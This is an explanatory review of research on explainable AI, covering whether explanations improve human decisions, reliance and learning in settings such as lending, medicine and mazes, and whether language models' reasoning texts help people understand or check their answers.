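In their position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that explainability researchers have been inventing methods before deciding what the methods are for. They used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as including a user study. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate.

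They still want researchers to develop methods, but they want each paper to define its goal, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, name a real use, and evaluate the explanation with users in that setting. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* says that dozens of position papers have described what the field lacks, but often too vaguely for researchers to know when they have fixed it. These requirements are at least specific enough for readers to tell when a paper fails to meet them.

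The main counterargument is that user studies are slow and expensive, while new methods can be useful to engineers straight away. Liao and colleagues paid online participants $6 for a survey that took most of them 20 to 40 minutes. At that rate, two groups of 1,940 would cost about $23,000 in payments alone. Experts are harder to recruit, even with higher pay. In an account published by AIhub, researchers who tested explanations with working fraud analysts describe many logistical problems, because the analysts had to take time away from their normal jobs. The researchers began their next project with a simplified task and substitute users.

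Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that quick work on methods can pay off, but they doubt that explainable AI's problems will resolve themselves as deep learning's did. Deep learning researchers could see accuracy improving long before they had a theory, while explainable AI has no comparable measure of progress. Suh and colleagues add that researchers test AI models on datasets even though these also took a long time to collect and contain human biases.

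Large studies are expensive, so it makes sense not to run one for every small change to a method. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest testing whether an automatic metric predicts how well people do on a particular task, then using it for that task. The bank could run one careful study with its officers to see whether any metric predicts their decisions, and use that metric to screen later versions of the attribution lists. The bank would have to repeat the study if it gave the lists to applicants, because a metric that works for loan officers may not work for Ruth.

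## Do explanations help people decide better or learn anything lasting?

A bank that gives its loan officers explanations of a model mostly wants them to make better lending decisions. Understanding the model is a means to that end but does not guarantee it. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a simple formula were best at predicting the model's output but no better than others at correcting its mistakes. Researchers therefore also measure the quality of people's decisions.

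### What counts as helping

If the officers at Ruth's bank see the model's recommendation on every application, the bank could count how many of their final decisions are right. Researchers call it complementary performance when people working with an AI do better than either does alone. The bank could also check for appropriate reliance, meaning that officers follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Or it could switch the model off after six months and see whether the officers had become better lenders.

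Good results on one of these measures don't guarantee good results on the others. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The AI's explanations let both see whether its answer is right, so they accept its right answers and otherwise classify the image themselves. Both rely on the AI perfectly, but Avery's accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

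Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by how each case turned out. Two loan applicants might fill in identical forms and get the same favourable prediction, but one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who followed the model both times relied on it appropriately only for the applicant who repaid, even though the officer couldn't have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether people follow the AI when it is more likely than they are to be right. This test is fairer to the officer but harder to apply, because someone has to estimate how accurate the officer and the model are on similar cases.

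Most studies still use the usual definition and count how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. An explanation can raise both numbers, as in this hypothetical result for 100 applications.

| | Advice alone | Advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that officers accept (out of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong advice that officers accept (out of 20) | 8 | 14 |
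| Correct final decisions (out of 100) | 76 | 78 |

With explanations, the officers get two more decisions right but catch only six of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 12. They would have got even more decisions right, 80, if they had copied the model every time. A study that reported only the last row would make the explanations look like a success, even though the officers had become less watchful.

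Whether greater acceptance improves decisions depends on how accurate the model is. These explanations raise acceptance of right advice by 10 percentage points and of wrong advice by 30. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, the officers' accuracy changes by 0.10*a* − 0.30(1 − *a*), which is positive only when *a* is above 0.75. If the model were right about only 60 of the 100 applications, the same explanations would lower the officers' score from 72 to 66.

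### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people sorted cases into categories, and each person worked under only one condition. The studies used different tasks and scales, so Haag expressed each difference in average accuracy in standard deviations, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to more precise studies.

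| Comparison | Pooled difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help (about 4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone (7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| *The same, studies at low risk of bias* | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| *The same, studies at high risk of bias* | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| *The same, feature attributions* | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
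| *The same, similar examples* | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| *The same, counterfactuals* | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

For the bank's loan officers, an effect of 0.09 meant only 0.4 extra correct decisions out of 32, while 0.52 would mean about two. If scores follow a bell curve, someone with explained advice would outscore someone with no help about 64% of the time, but would outscore someone with plain advice only about 53% of the time. Most of the benefit in the first row therefore comes from the AI's advice, and very little from the explanations.

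Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated four of the 33 studies as having a high risk of bias, and these reported the largest benefits. Common problems were that researchers did not describe how they had assigned people to groups, or that they had excluded participants afterwards. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled difference falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so it is no longer statistically significant.

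Of the three kinds of explanation, only feature attributions had a significant benefit on their own, but the three did not differ significantly from one another. The intervals for counterfactuals and examples are wide enough to include a benefit as large as that of attributions, so a bank could not use these figures to choose among the three.

Most of the results are compatible with the same small benefit, although an average this small could include large benefits in some studies and harm in others. Haag concludes that the effect depends heavily on the setting, and about half of the variation between results was beyond what chance would produce. But after Haag removed five outlying results, that share fell to 15% and the average was 0.10.

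Haag's analysis excludes studies in which people predicted the model's output or saw explanations only after deciding. It therefore provides no evidence about how well explanations help people understand a model, and very little about learning.

### Explanations that persuade

The gain may be small because explanations persuade people whether or not the AI is right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. In many earlier studies the AI was far more accurate than people, so anything that made them follow it more often would have looked helpful. In one study on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

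Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 people. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually the influential words that LIME had picked out. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that the researchers wrote with the help of a preparation book.

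On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score reached 89%, which is complementary performance because it beat both people and the AI working alone. People who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, even when an expert had chosen the highlights. For beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little.

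The book reviews are an exception, since people who saw highlights did about 5% better on them when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these obvious mistakes taught them to rely on the AI less. If so, an explanation is less persuasive when the reader can easily see that the answer is wrong.

The researchers also tried highlighting the words that supported each of the two possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI's low-confidence answers less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting these answers helps only if people can tell which ones are wrong.

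Other kinds of explanation can also increase people's agreement with a model without improving their decisions. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) used models that first identify named features, such as the total of a player's cards in blackjack, and then base their recommendation on them. They studied 12 people with dermatology expertise and 104 lay people who played blackjack. The named features brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not make them significantly more accurate.

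### Explanations that take too long to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide, perhaps without noticing, whether an explanation is worth the effort. In the experiment on plates of food, adding up the fat in a list of ingredients takes about as much work as judging the plate, so people may accept the AI's answer without checking it, even if the explanation doesn't convince them.

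The researchers tested this with mazes, whose difficulty they could control. They asked people which of four exits led out. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

The experiments involved 731 people in total, and varied the costs and benefits of checking:

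- Harder mazes: in mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, the highlighted path did not significantly reduce overreliance. In mazes of 50 × 50 squares it did, because checking the path was much easier than solving the maze.
- Harder explanations: people overrelied more when the explanation was a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it was a highlighted path.
- Easier explanations: in a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.
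- Higher pay: people overrelied less when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent.

In a final experiment, 76 participants put a higher value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

People who received the written directions overrelied on the AI about as much as people who received no explanation. If the mere presence of an explanation made people trust an AI, the directions should have increased overreliance.

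The mazes are unusually favourable to explanations, though, because every wrong answer came with a visible error, which a wrong loan recommendation doesn't have. A program that can colour a path blue when it crosses a wall could also reject that path and look for another.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found direct evidence that people skip explanations. Their participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final decision. In some conditions, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one of the explanations. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the hidden instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

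This may have been a sensible use of their time. In the case with the hidden instruction, the AI agreed with what everyone had already chosen, and people generally spent about 46% less time on the final decision when the AI agreed with them. Taking longer didn't go with better decisions either. People who took under two seconds over the final decision were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took over 20 seconds, although people probably took longer over harder cases. Average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's suggestions, which is about what they would have scored by copying the AI.

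### Explanations that cannot settle the question

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. If it labels a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may conclude that the film is terrible.

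The cases where explanations help can be compared to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. An AI can do the slow search and leave a person the quick check. But the check may show only that the AI's explanation is wrong, not what the right answer is. If an AI highlights a path through a maze and the path crosses a wall, a person can see that this path is wrong but can't tell from it whether the maze has a way out.

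Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such advantage, and in the remaining three, people with the AI had the advantage even without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, when the studies' results were already known. The evidence would be stronger if people who had not seen the results had done it.

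The maze experiments cannot show whether an explanation helps more by being easy to check or by letting people verify the answer, because a highlighted path does both. The review highlights help separate the two, since people could read them in a moment but could not use them to prove the answer. These highlights brought no overall gain, which supports Fok and Weld's view. Fok and Weld also suggest a further test, in which people have to find the nearest of three exits from a maze. They predict that paths to all three exits will help, but that a path to only one won't, because people can't tell whether another exit is closer.

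If Fok and Weld are right, explanations can do little for many of the decisions people most want help with. No explanation can prove that Ruth will repay a loan, because that depends partly on future events. At best, it can expose a bad reason for the recommendation. The recommendation may still be correct, so the officer has to assess the application from the beginning.

Their argument also implies that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. A justification that differs from how the AI found its answer would still help if it let people confirm the answer.

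### Clinicians and a biased model

In medicine, regulators hope explanations will expose an AI's bad reasons. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

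Each clinician was to diagnose two patients alone, three with help from a standard AI model, and three with help from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the regions the model had relied on. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps could draw attention to signs of age, such as low bone density, that had no bearing on the diagnosis.

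Working alone, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the AI's predictions moved them from that, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the damage from the biased models. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they could have undone more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse, but they almost certainly did not undo all of it. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A highlighted bone means little to someone who doesn't know that the model is supposed to rely on the lungs, or who assumes that it has detected something they missed.

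Explanations also added little benefit in two other studies with doctors, where the AI's advice was not deliberately biased. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and then to 88.5% when saliency maps were added, but the second increase was not significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs. An AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. The usefulness doctors reported did not correlate with whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions.

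### Making people think first

If people accept an AI's advice because they don't think about it, a designer could make them think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing. Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. Some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

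The 199 participants had to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each, and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave figures for flavour and carbohydrates. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so its suggestion was wrong. The table shows how accurately participants chose the ingredient to remove.

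| Measure | No AI | Plain explanations | Explanations with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the right answer when the AI's advice about a meal was wrong. But people given cognitive forcing still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI, and it made no significant difference over all the meals. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that accuracy after right advice fell from roughly 72% to 67%, so people seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. The study had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

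People rated the designs with cognitive forcing as more complex. Across the whole study, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

Cognitive forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed such thinking more. Among the rest, the increase from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove, which was the easier part of the task.

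### Evidence instead of advice

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, goes further and proposes that AI stop giving people recommendations. Miller compares two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller described them in a talk, only three people in an audience of over 100 preferred Bluster.

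Most explainable AI resembles Bluster, because its explanations justify an answer the AI has already given. An officer at Ruth's bank who disagrees with a refusal can learn why the model refused, but not the reasons for lending. Under Miller's proposal, called evaluative AI, the officer would propose a decision and see the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that this fits how experts think, since they tend to come up with a few likely options by intuition and then test them. It would also give people no recommendation to follow blindly. Miller recommends it for fairly important decisions that are infrequent enough to leave time to compare options.

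Miller's paper is an argument, not an experiment, and an audience's preference for Prudence is not evidence that Prudence improves decisions. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, the usual definition is

weight of evidence = log [P(*e* | *h*) ÷ P(*e* | not *h*)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 10% of the bank's borrowers who repaid had missed a card payment, compared with 30% of those who defaulted. Ruth's missed payment has a weight of log(0.10 ÷ 0.30) = −1.1 for the hypothesis that she will repay. If her income is twice as common among people who repaid as among people who defaulted, her income has a weight of log 2 = +0.7. The officer would see both weights and decide how they compare with everything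 else on the form.

In Le and colleagues' experiments, people who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation. They also ignored good advice slightly more often. This drawback would probably be larger with an AI much more accurate than its users, because they would not see its answer, the most useful information it could provide.

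### What people can do when the AI is gone

Researchers measure what people have learned by testing them on new cases without the AI. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments of this kind on decisions about nutrition. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions at the time but did not learn. The same was true when people made their own choice before seeing the recommendation and explanation. People learned only when they saw an explanation without a recommendation and had to work out the answer themselves, which also improved their immediate decisions.

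The result fits research on self-explaining, in which people learn by working out reasons for themselves. It also shows that a method that reduces overreliance may not help people learn. Making people decide first, one of the cognitive forcing methods that reduced overreliance, did not teach them anything in Gajos and Mamykina's study.

People may also be able to learn even when the AI gives a recommendation. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested a system that predicts what a person is likely to choose and explains why the AI's choice is better. At the bank, such a system might predict that an officer would refuse anyone who had just changed jobs, and explain that these applicants repay as often as others with the same income and debts. People who saw explanations like this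 became better at deciding on their own than people whose explanations only justified the AI's choice, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. The method depends on predicting people's mistakes correctly, so it suits tasks where many people make the same ones.

People can also learn the wrong thing from explanations. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) gave people correct AI advice with incorrect explanations. People picked up the faulty reasoning and did worse when they later worked without the AI. If Ruth's officer kept reading that the model had refused applicants because of short job tenures, the officer might learn to refuse such applicants, even though the model was refusing them for other reasons. A faithful explanation of a biased model can also teach the bias, so to help people learn, the reason it gives has to be true of borrowers as well as of the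 model.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut et al., 2025) tested whether chess grandmasters could learn new ideas from AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. The researchers searched the program's internal workings for ideas that were not typical of human games. They kept those they could teach to another program, and found chess positions that illustrated each one. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. They learned from examples rather than verbal explanations because nobody had a name for the ideas.

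Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the new ideas rather than from practice with unusual positions. They were also among the best players in the world, so they could work out for themselves why a surprising move was good. A loan officer who disagrees with a model can't work through an applicant's next five years in the same way to see who was right.

These experiments tested people soon after they had worked with the AI, so they can't show how long the learning lasts. The bank could find out by giving some officers recommendations with explanations and others recommendations alone, then testing both groups without the model several months later. It would need both groups because officers may get better at lending through experience alone.

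## Do people understand a language model better when it explains itself?

Readers tend to treat a model's self-explanation as an account of its thinking because, unlike a saliency map, it is fluent text, and it comes from the same system whose behaviour it describes. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) illustrates how both Claude and ChatGPT show users a summary of the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. Users therefore read a shortened version of a text that may itself leave out much of the computation.

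A language model's explanation could help people check its answer or understand the model. Suppose a model assesses Ruth's loan application and writes that her debts are 19% of her income, which is too high. A loan officer can check the answer by redoing the division and deciding whether 19% really is too high. But the officer still wouldn't know whether the model would have lent to Ruth if she had owed less. Someone who understood the model would know that. If the model instead truthfully wrote that it had refused her because of her postcode, the officer would understand the refusal but still not know whether Ruth would repay.

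Most studies with human readers have tested only one of these. *ReTrace* (2025), a study of interactive charts of a model's reasoning, tested both. Its 18 participants had to say whether the model's answer was correct and at what point in the reasoning the model was confident of it.

### Which sentence mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influenced later ones. They used two models whose full reasoning anyone can read, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, and 15 easy arithmetic problems. Both models solved all 15.

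To measure influence, the researchers deleted one sentence from the reasoning, kept all the others, and had the model write a later sentence again. If *q* is the problem and *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ are the sentences before sentence *t*, then an earlier sentence *c* influenced sentence *t* when

*M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁) ≠ *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ without *c*)

Here *M* is the sentence that the model writes next, and ≠ means that the two versions differ in meaning. The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words, so only the deletion could change the sentence. Another language model rated the similarity of the two versions on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept only the clear cases, those rated at most 2 or at least 8.

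Then 80 native English speakers with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Each question showed the reasoning up to a certain sentence and marked four earlier sentences, and readers had to pick the only one that had influenced it. As a hint, they saw what the model wrote when the influential sentence was missing.

Readers were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best reader scored 48%. Technical background, education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the readers chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only 40% of the time. Readers did better with DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than with Qwen-3 (21%), where they did worse than guessing.

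One question shows why the test is so hard. It uses a problem that asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model went on to something else. A sensible reader would instead pick the earlier sentence that restates the numbers.

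But the 60 metres also appear in the problem, so the model could still find the number after the researchers deleted the sentence that restated it. Deleting one sentence at a time misses this kind of overlap. The method also counts a change in what the model writes next, even if the model would have reached the same answer anyway. A reader could therefore understand how the model worked out the distance and still fail the test. The result does show that people can't tell from reading a chain of thought how the model got from one sentence to the next. Levy and colleagues could not run the test on Claude or ChatGPT because they had no direct access to those systems' reasoning.

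Reasoning that improves a model's accuracy may be unpleasant for people to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared several kinds of reasoning text as training material for language models. Reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 improved the models' accuracy the most, but people rated it the most frustrating and the hardest to predict and understand. People gave summaries of the same reasoning better ratings, but models trained on the summaries were less accurate.

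### Predicting the next answer

A reader who can't trace the influence of each sentence might still learn enough to predict what the model will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The explanation was either a chain of thought or a reason GPT-4 wrote after answering.

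The researchers made the related questions in seven ways and collected 100 predictions for each.

| How the related question differed | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Overturned an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
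| Replaced a key word | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| *All questions* | *61.4%* | *63.4%* |

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but people got only about two more predictions right in every 100. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, except that people read an explanation rather than trying and failing to give one.

The paper's results with people are too weak to support its conclusion that explanations help people predict the model. With 700 predictions, chance could easily produce a difference of two percentage points, and the gains for individual question types are even less certain. The study is also too small to rule out a real benefit of several points. The increase in confidence is much larger, though seeing each question twice may account for some of it.

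The volunteers also wrote down how they made each prediction, and their notes suggest when an explanation helps. One volunteer had to predict whether GPT-4 would say that few American students are guaranteed lunch at school. The explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, which was also relevant to the new question. In another case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer inferred from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, although the explanation did not settle what GPT-4 would say about the police. The researchers give this as an example of a persuasive detail that misled someone.

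### Solving problems with the reasoning on screen

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning text helps people get the right answer. In theEXPERIMENT, 559 people worked on ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test, with an AI to consult. One group saw only the AI's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning and then had to press a button to see the answer. The AI was right on five of the ten problems.

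| Measure | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems people solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Confidence in each answer (0 to 100) | 80.7 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People trusted the AI significantly more when they saw either form of reasoning, but they didn't solve more problems. All three groups thought they had solved about eight, even though the researchers had promised them extra money for an accurate estimate. People's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores.

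The group with the full reasoning solved significantly fewer problems than the others. The length of the text may not be the reason, because this group also used a different model. The other two groups used GPT-5, which provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers took the full reasoning from a smaller model called gpt-oss-20b. They chose problems on which both models did equally well, but the smaller model's reasoning for its wrong answers may still have been more misleading. The button could also have affected the result.

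The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is cleaner because GPT-5 wrote both. The difference of 0.07 problems was not significant. The figures in the paper imply a 95% interval from about 0.37 fewer problems to 0.23 more, so summaries are unlikely to have helped by more than a quarter of a problem out of ten. Most studies in this field provide weaker evidence that an explanation made little difference.

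Among participants given the AI's full reasoning, 35% said they had mostly taken its answers, and 21% said they had worked out their own answer first and then compared. Among those given summaries, the shares were 28% and 29%. One in ten people with the full reasoning found it a burden, and some asked the AI for a shorter version.

### Six layouts for the same solution

The layout of the reasoning might matter more than its length. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this with 50 people at a university. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, factual question-answering and logic in six formats, and the researchers kept only the problems it got right in all six. They planted one error in some of the solutions. Each participant looked at one problem in all six formats and said where the error was, if there was one.

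| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted errors located | Would rely on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| The most common of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
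| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

The plan was the most popular format, but people located only 57% of the errors in it, compared with 95.5% in the plain reasoning. Their opinions also depended on how the researchers asked. When people rated each format separately, they were most willing to rely on the plain reasoning. When they compared the formats afterwards, 16 said the plan gave them the most confidence in a decision, 15 chose the smaller problems, and only four chose the plain reasoning.

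Lim and colleagues also emphasise that people raised the most false alarms with the smaller problems, although they had rated this format best for locating errors. This is a little unfair to the participants, who located 90.5% of the errors in it. The false-alarm rates also come from very few answers, because each person judged each format once and only some of the solutions were correct. The rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably mean two false alarms in 26 answers and five in 24. The difference between the plan and the plain reasoning in how often people located errors is too large to dismiss because of the small number of answers, but it still needs a larger study. People may also have spotted an error in one format because they had just seen a correct solution in another.

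### Reasons for believing a false headline

All these participants could in principle work out the answer themselves. People often can't do that with an unfamiliar news headline, so a fluent explanation may do more harm there. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked people to rate 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labeled each headline true or false, and participants could change their rating. About half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3.

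A wrong verdict by itself raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72. For example, one false headline announced an event by Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation. The AI called it true and described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

These explanations could not have helped anyone understand the model, because the researchers fixed the verdict before GPT-3 wrote a reason for it. For every headline, they made it complete the words "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". The experiment shows how persuasive a made-up reason can be. It doesn't show how often current models produce one, because the researchers selected the most relevant explanations and GPT-3 is now very old.

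Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The deceptive explanations weren't necessarily better arguments. People who already suspect that a headline is false can change their rating only a little when an honest explanation agrees with them, but a lot when a deceptive one disagrees. The comparison between wrong verdicts with and without explanations is the stronger result because it avoids this problem.

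Readers believed false headlines less when the reasons given would not have supported the verdict even if they were true. But people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

The whole experiment had 1,192 participants, 589 of whom rated headlines. The others rated trivia, which Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) included in an earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. At least one trivia item appears to be marked incorrectly. The researchers counted the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines don't depend on that item.

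### Steps that people can check one at a time

If people can't judge a long argument as a whole, a designer could split it into steps for them to check separately. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a language model write each step with everything a reader needs to verify it, including its goal, assumptions and result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could correct that step and have the model redo the rest.

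In the experiment, 80 people checked a model's solutions to four arithmetic problems, and two of the solutions were wrong. About half of the people used the new format, and the rest saw an ordinary chain of thought.

| Measure | Separate steps | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
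| People who recognised at least one mistake | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

Only people's ratings favoured the new format. They rated it significantly easier to use and more useful, but they judged slightly fewer solutions correctly, and fewer of them ever recognised a mistake. The difference in correct judgments was not significant, so the format may not have done any harm, but it didn't produce the improvement that a designer would expect from the ratings.

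Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled the benefit, since the separate steps took about three times as much text. Fok and Weld would probably expect better results from steps that are quick to verify. In arithmetic, though, people can already check an ordinary solution against the problem, so the new format could not help much.

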